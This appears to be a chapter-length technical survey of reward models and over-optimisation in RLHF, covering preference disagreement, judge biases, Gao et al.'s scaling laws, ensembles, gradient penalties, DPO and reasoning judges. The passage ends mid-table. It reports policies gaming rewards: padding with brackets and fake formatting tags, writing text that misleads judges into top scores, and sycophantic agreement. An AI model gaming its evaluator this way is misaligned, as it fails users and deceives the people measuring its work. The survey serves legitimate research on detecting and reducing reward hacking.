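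Some disagreement in medicine probably reflects differences in values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had 25 physicians choose between clinical actions in 50 cases. Pairs of physicians agreed on between 38 and 82 per cent of the cases, and the paper attributes the disagreement to real differences in values. However, each physician answered each case only once, so some of the disagreement must also come from individual physicians' inconsistency.

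### One reward for a divided population

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want detail. The first two columns of numbers give each group's Bradley–Terry scores for three answers to the same question. The last column gives the scores from a single reward model fitted to both groups' combined labels.

| Answer | Users who want brevity | Users who want detail | Fitted reward |
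|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Half a page | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Two pages | −3 | 2 | 0 |

The users who want brevity choose two sentences over half a page in 88 per cent of comparisons, while the others choose half a page in 95 per cent. Half a page therefore wins about 54 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and by symmetry it also beats two pages. A policy that maximises the fitted reward writes half a page for everyone, which is neither group's first choice. The lead of 0.14 points is small, but GRPO standardises the scores and would turn it into a full-sized advantage.

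If 60 per cent of users wanted brevity, a two-sentence answer would get the highest fitted score, even though the other 40 per cent would like it least.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether LLM judges and reward models express less confidence about pairs on which people disagree. An LLM judge named a winner in 73.1 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of those on which they disagreed. It named a winner in only 42.6 per cent of the pairs that most people had called a tie. For reward models, the researchers checked whether a small gap between two scores predicted disagreement. The gap predicted it slightly worse than chance, even when they trained the reward model on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

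### Modelling the disagreement

One proposed remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each response a mean and a variance. If response A's mean is one point above response B's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that almost nobody will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 23 per cent will.

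This model picked the preferred response about as accurately as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4 against 66.3 per cent on MultiPref) and was better at detecting disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, it rated the disputed pair as more divisive 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent for an ordinary model and 50 per cent for guessing. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts how many annotators will give each grade from 1 to 5 reached 64.8 per cent. These gains are modest. Zhang and colleagues used the predictions to find divisive benchmark prompts and left training a policy on such rewards to future work.

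A personalised reward would instead give each user or group its own scores. In the example above, every user would get their favourite answer, provided the system could identify each user's type. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised and distributional rewards relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers had chosen. Such tests can show that a method recovers the kinds of differences that were simulated, but real users may differ in other ways.

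Personalisation also helps little when an unknown user makes an ambiguous request, and the model may need to ask what they meant. LLM judges can discourage such questions. On underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

### Biases towards length, formatting and agreement

Annotators can also share a bias, and high agreement then hides it. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference labels favour longer responses overall. This is consistent with the disputes over length in the table of causes, since most people may prefer longer answers while a large minority prefers shorter ones. However, the story comparisons in *Rubric Curriculum RL* showed no significant preference for longer or shorter texts.

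Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written response that agreed with the user over a correct one. This tendency became widely known through a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Experts may also judge by the wrong qualities. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) checked 26,804 blinded comparisons by clinicians against clinicians' safety ratings, and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

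Automatic judges prefer some kinds of response over others even where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues' LLM judge compared pairs of responses that both refused a request. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 per cent of their comparisons and lost 12 per cent, while refusals that plainly stated the model's inability to comply won 22 per cent and lost 71 per cent.

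Formatting can lead a judge to a correct verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response comforts the user and offers advice as a bulleted list, and the other lectures about anxiety. The judge picks the comforting response but cites its list format. To measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for unsound reasons, the paper compares their written reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the specialised judge RRM-32B and the general model Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate, at 74.7 and 74.1 per cent. But 59.0 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40.0 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

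Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, at 5.6 per cent, so the measure may partly reflect how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts with no systematic differences in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7 per cent of the time, so much of their accuracy elsewhere may come from cues that have little to do with literary quality.

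### LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of literary judgement, built from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Its labels are upvotes, which readers give to stories they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them, and all the training stories are older than the test stories.

An upvote count depends on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25 per cent. The more popular story also had to be the newer one, so that its lead could not come from having been online longer. After this filtering, the preferred story was still the longer one in 65 per cent of pairs. A reward model could exploit length even if longer stories are better on average, so the researchers removed pairs until longer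 and shorter stories were preferred equally often.

Filtering mattered more than the amount of data, because extra pairs did not make up for biases in the labels. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs not matched for posting time levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy on the test set. With 1.03 million pairs matched for time but not balanced for length, it reached 70 per cent and usually picked the longer story.

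The best reward models trained on the filtered data agreed with the labels on 78 per cent of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the untrained LLM judges, reached 73 per cent, and small open models scored 58 to 66 per cent. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when judging narrative quality. But their model learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, which was only 70 per cent accurate as a judge, so those explanations may have caused the drop. *Beyond Correctness* found that reward models that reason scored 30 per cent higher than those that do not.

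The 78 per cent figure measures agreement with one community's votes on stories written by people. To test the reward model on machine-written stories, Fein and colleagues had two GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers then compared the stories that the reward model had ranked first and last, and chose the top-ranked story 56.4 per cent of the time. That is a small margin between the highest- and lowest-ranked of 64 stories, though the workers' own inconsistency would also have narrowed it. On five other collections of writing comparisons, mostly of edited machine-written text, the reward model's accuracy ranged from 47 to 67 per cent. These lower figures probably better indicate how the reward model would perform in training, because a policy in training produces machine-written text.

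### What reward-model benchmarks measure

General benchmarks mostly avoid questions of taste. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks where one answer is demonstrably better, partly because preferences are subjective. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the only good response above three others, so random scoring is right 25 per cent of the time. Five of the six domains are factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The best model in the original paper averaged 84.1 per cent.

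The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to a subjective task because its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise, training would push the policy towards one arbitrary colour more strongly than away from mistakes.

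### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

RewardBench 2 scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model performs at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, and the results correlated with the RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They then used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 of the reward models. Low-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. However, some of the top-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all, and these had started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

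The theory of over-optimisation suggests that the contrast could arise because best-of-16 selection chooses among responses the original policy already writes, while PPO can move the policy towards responses unlike any in the benchmark.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that a reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to the policy's gain, even when they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

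Their explanation is that some errors do no harm, and a few even help. If a reward model overrates a bad response but still scores it below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and training suppresses it anyway. An error about a response that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. A helpful error can occur when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 30 per cent, and the rest have −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards each response is its probability times its advantage:

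best: 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014

mediocre: 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372

With an accurate reward, training pushes about 26 times as hard towards the mediocre response, and the policy can keep producing it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 prevents this. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that does not penalize ranking errors when every inferior response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak.

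Accuracy also doesn't measure how easily a policy can exploit a reward model. Nvidia's researchers compared reward models of different sizes for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train general reasoning models. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The researchers concluded that a better RewardBench score does not necessarily mean a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to their own base model instead of downloading that model.

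## Simulated experiments with learned reward models

Finding the point at which training starts to make a policy worse requires measuring quality at many stages of training and for many reward models. Human labels are too expensive for this, because the differences are small and each measurement needs many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people.

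The experimenters treat this gold reward model's scores as true quality. They use the gold model to label pairs of responses, then train smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimise a policy against a proxy and score the policy's responses with the gold model throughout optimisation.

Labels from a gold model are cheap, and they are consistent because they don't vary with annotators' care or taste. But the experiment cannot detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The gold model and the proxies came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors, which the experiment would count as quality.

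One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, so more selection had made the answer worse. But the best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

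The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons and used it to optimise a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, by best-of-n selection or by PPO without a KL penalty. They fitted the average gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average, with one formula for each method:

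best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α mainly determines how fast quality rises at first, and β mainly determines how soon it starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The table uses the illustrative values α = 0.3 and β = 0.1.

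| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.62 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The policy achieves more than three-quarters of the possible gain by a KL divergence of 9 and reaches the maximum at about six times that divergence. At a divergence of 403, it is no better than when it started. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

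The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the peak is at a KL divergence of 9, which takes about 22,000 samples per prompt and gives a gain of 0.9. About 150 samples per prompt would give a gain of 0.8.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They chose it because it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and it cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

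They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, because the proxy's scores for those responses no longer follow the gold scores. Independent noise of ordinary size would only have slowed the rise.

### Model size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak is sensitive to small changes in β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.09 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the gain from 0.74 to 0.93.

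Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Contrary to what one might expect, the more capable policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

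At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, but the penalised ones had a higher proxy score. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point.

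KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The formula also suggests that collecting new labels during training would help. If a developer divides a distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the predicted gain increases by βd·log k. In the example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to about 1.76, because each round repeats the steep early part of the curve. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption with repeated training.

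### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues' proxies of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. But α and β varied too irregularly with the amount of data to give a formula.

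Aouad and colleagues returned to this question in 2026 with much larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score. They then compared these peaks with their theoretical prediction that the gain grows as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

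Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the prediction accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy it accounted for 99.2 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for growth proportional to √M and 57.1 per cent for growth proportional to M. When the researchers added random labelling errors that reversed about a third of the labels, the prediction accounted for slightly less of the variation, about 95 to 96 per cent.

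The results are clear evidence of diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Growth proportional to log M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, where it is nearly linear in log M, and because each fit used only ten reward models. With clean labels, however, √log M fitted the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

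The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. Part of the improvement must come from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less improvement.

The researchers did not train any policies. They tested best-of-n selection and a calculation that reweights 8,192 sampled responses by their proxy scores to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods only choose among responses that the original policy can already write. Because the researchers used the gold score to locate each peak, the results show the quality achievable with the data if the developer stops at the right moment.

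### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

A policy can exploit a fault in one reward model more easily than a fault that several share. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. The table shows three ways to combine the scores for two invented responses.

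| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

The mean ranks response B higher because of a single score that is probably wrong. The other two methods are pessimistic, meaning they lower the reward when the models disagree, so they rank response A higher. Pessimism has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on an ordinary reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the preference data cover the relevant responses.

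Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxy models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic method showed over-optimisation. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones, compared with a single 44-million-parameter reward model. Simply averaging the ensemble's rewards also helped, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually fell.

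Over-optimisation was harder to stop with PPO. The pessimistic rewards reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop over-optimisation, and it considerably reduced the final gold score. Four or five reward models were usually enough, and using an ensemble helped even when the proxy reward models were larger or trained on more data.

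These ensembles protect against errors that differ between seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied errors that the members share. They trained reward models on human preferences about summaries and chat responses, and on data about whether a summary agrees with its source. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model. It was trained on the same data, so it could share the smaller models' errors, and the researchers therefore also used a separate LLM judge.

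"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds and turned each copy into five reward models. On ordinary test data, all 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries or chat responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, because it moved the policy towards responses that suited the particular reward model used in training.

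Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one, and both kinds worked better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat policies overused formulaic answers. All members of an ensemble rewarded these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The results suggest that Coste and colleagues' success came partly from their design, in which a gold model supplied the labels and the simulated labelling errors were random.

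Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has tried to make ensembles more efficient. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output layers that reached about the same gold score as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other approaches, including averaging the parameters of several reward models and combining specialised components inside one. Such methods often save compute by sharing more of the network, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models with more in common are more likely to make the same mistakes.

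### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the training of the policy and left the reward model as it was. If adding a stray bracket to an answer raises its score from 2 to 5, the score is almost certainly wrong, since two nearly identical answers should be about equally good. Such an error forms a narrow peak in the reward. Near a narrow peak, small changes to the policy's parameters change the average reward a lot, so the gradient tends to be large. The method therefore adds a penalty on the size of the gradient:

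objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to estimate the effect of the penalty. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

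The proof that flatter peaks go with more accurate rewards treats responses as points in a continuous space and assumes that true quality changes gradually across it. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well, so the case for the method depends mainly on experiments.

In the experiment on following general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer. The researchers tuned each method separately and used the win rate on training prompts for early stopping.

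| Training method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size, although the researchers repeated only the 1.5B experiment with new starting policies and reward models. In those repeats, the penalty's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak.

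The KL penalty also helped, even though these runs already stopped early. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty only acts like early stopping. One possible reason for the difference is that Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than PPO, without PPO's limit on each update.

The resets in the table replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In a separate experiment on summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. They also helped two of the other three policies and made almost no difference to the last. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. A weaker KL penalty without resets did not achieve the same gold score.

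Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies on school mathematics problems with a small LLM judge that could see the correct answer. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5 per cent, and with the gradient penalty 67.8 per cent. These figures count correct answers, so they don't depend on another model's ratings. In runs with a smaller policy, the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

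A gradient penalty probably will not remove every kind of error. For example, a reward model that gives slightly more points for each extra paragraph has a broad slope with no narrow peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong, though they did not see this happen.

### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β). Rearranging that formula gives the reward that a policy would be optimal for, up to a constant for each prompt:

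r = β × log(p/p_ref)

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it fits the preference labels. If the labels imply that response A beats response B 90 per cent of the time, A's reward must exceed B's by log 9. To produce that difference, training must multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 9², or 81, when β = 0.5, and by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, when β = 0.1.

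*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. It used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. In place of the gold model, GPT-4 compared each summary with one from the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a small β often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a curve of the best-of-n type fitted them about equally well.

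IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods, and with the largest policy it showed hardly any. Larger policies were generally more robust, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference. The results are compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models had been more robust in the earlier experiments. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

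Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that the labels do not cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and one label ranks the first above the second while another ranks them the other way round. DPO fits these labels as well as it can as long as training leaves the ratio between the first two responses' probabilities unchanged. A policy that almost always writes the third response can therefore fit the labels just as well as one that never does. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data. A separate reward model can also overrate responses outside its training data, but a developer can test it on new responses before training a policy. With DPO, the same parameters determine both the reward and what the policy writes.

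## Simulated experiments with judges that reason before scoring

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Developers can also use more computing power for the reward by having a judge reason before scoring. The judge might check the claims in a response, compare the response with the request, and revise its first impression. *Think-RM* describes such judges as more robust than ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models.

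The proposal also brings verifiable rewards into subjective tasks. A program can check whether a judge's verdict on two cover letters matches a known label, even though it cannot check whether a letter is good. Developers can therefore train the judge by reinforcement learning on labelled examples, then use it to train a policy on requests that have no labels.

### How judges learn to reason

Early LLM judges reasoned only because their prompts told them to. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained the reasoning itself, starting from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

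1. Build pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response has a wrong answer. For 17,000 requests from chatbot users, an LLM alters the request and answers the altered version, and that answer serves as the worse response to the original request.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders. For each order, the judge writes several pieces of reasoning, each ending in a verdict.
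3. Give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A consistency rule pays the reward only if the judge is right in both orders. Without it, a judge that always picked the first response would be right half the time.
4. Update the judge with GRPO, which makes reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely.

The trained judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses. The method needs no human labels. But the chatbot pairs are probably easier to judge than many real comparisons, because one response in each pair answers a different request.

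DeepSeek had already developed a judge called DeepSeek-GRM for *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which studied whether more computation per judgement makes rewards more accurate. The table gives the accuracy that Whitehouse and colleagues reported for several judges on two parts of a benchmark. One part contains human preferences between chatbot responses, and the other contains responses that a program can check.

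| Judge | Human preferences | Checkable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B before J1 training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B, an ordinary reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 68.0% | 76.5% |

J1 training raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.2 points on checkable responses but by only 0.4 points on human preferences, where an ordinary reward model did best. The smaller model gained about four points on each. Combining 32 judgements per pair raised overall accuracy from 69.6 to 70.4 per cent for J1 70B and from 62.2 to 65.2 per cent for DeepSeek-GRM, which used a second model to help combine them.

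*RM-R1* (2025) trained judges to write a rubric and a rationale before giving a verdict. These judges matched or beat other reward models on three benchmarks. Removing parts of the method showed that the judges needed examples of high-quality reasoning to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

### Reasoning judges in policy training

All these benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore used reasoning judges to train policies. The researchers, from Meta and Yale University, followed Gao and colleagues' design but replaced the gold reward model with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. This gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on its scores.

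The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. GRPO then trained them with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

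where 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the gold score is 7, a prediction of 5 earns 0.95 and a prediction of 0 earns 0.40. An unusable output earns −1. This second stage helped mainly by reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if a judge gave 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the reward was 7.4. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

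Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most of these policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges generally led to higher peaks and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) likewise found that, on mathematics problems, a policy fooled larger judges less deeply than smaller ones from the same model family.

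Two possible remedies also failed to prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the reward at all four. They also gave the judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt. The rubrics brought its scores closer to the gold judge's, but the policies still hacked the reward.

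With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the standard of earlier simulations, these judges had prevented over-optimisation.

### How the policy achieved its high scores

Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The responses consistently contained text that misled the judge into giving a high score, rather than doing what the user asked. The gold judge's instructions already required very low marks for responses crafted to win high scores. They rewrote these instructions several times and added rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to recognise it.

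The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The table also includes a Llama policy that relied on a similar strategy and was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. Scores are approximate win rates against the baseline, after a statistical correction for style.

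| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

On creative writing, the two small policies outscored much stronger models by misleading the judge. The strategy therefore worked on different prompts and on a judge that wasn't used in training. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack. The benchmark also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results were easier to reproduce.

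The other two policies did not match this benchmark result. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the policies started from different models, so the Llama policy shows that such an outcome is possible but not how common it is.

### Why a rising gold score can mislead

Simulated experiments usually treat the gold judge's score as true quality, so they can reveal faults specific to the training judge but not faults that both judges share. The invented scores below show the difference.

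| Response | Quality | Gold judge | Close copy of the gold judge | Judge with a different fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Text that exploits the gold judge's fault | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Text that exploits the other judge's fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Quality falls to 0 whether a policy learns to maximise the last judge's score or the close copy's score. With the last judge, the gold score also falls, from 7 to 1, so the experimenters see the reward hacking. With the close copy, the gold score rises from 7 to 9. A more faithful copy of the gold judge can therefore make the gold score less useful for detecting reward hacking.

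A falling gold score is still good evidence that training has gone wrong, so the findings about non-reasoning judges are better supported than the apparent success of reasoning judges. A rising gold score could mean better responses or a more effective way of misleading both judges, and the reason for the rise may have changed during a run. The slow rise over the first several hundred steps could include real improvement, but the gold score alone isn't enough to tell. The same ambiguity affects earlier simulations in which a method, such as Coste and colleagues' ensembles, kept the gold score from falling.

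Liu and colleagues could recognise the problem by reading the responses, which plainly failed to do what the user had asked. It would be much harder to notice if both judges shared a bias towards, say, a confident tone. A sudden jump in reward is a good reason to read samples, though it can also come from a real advance. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to generate scientific ideas. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data, then climbed to almost 1 although the ideas had not improved. The researchers found the cause by reading responses with the maximum reward.

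### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why policies trained with some judges kept improving on the gold score. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on existing responses and the result of training policies with it. An agreement of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the trained policies |
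|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
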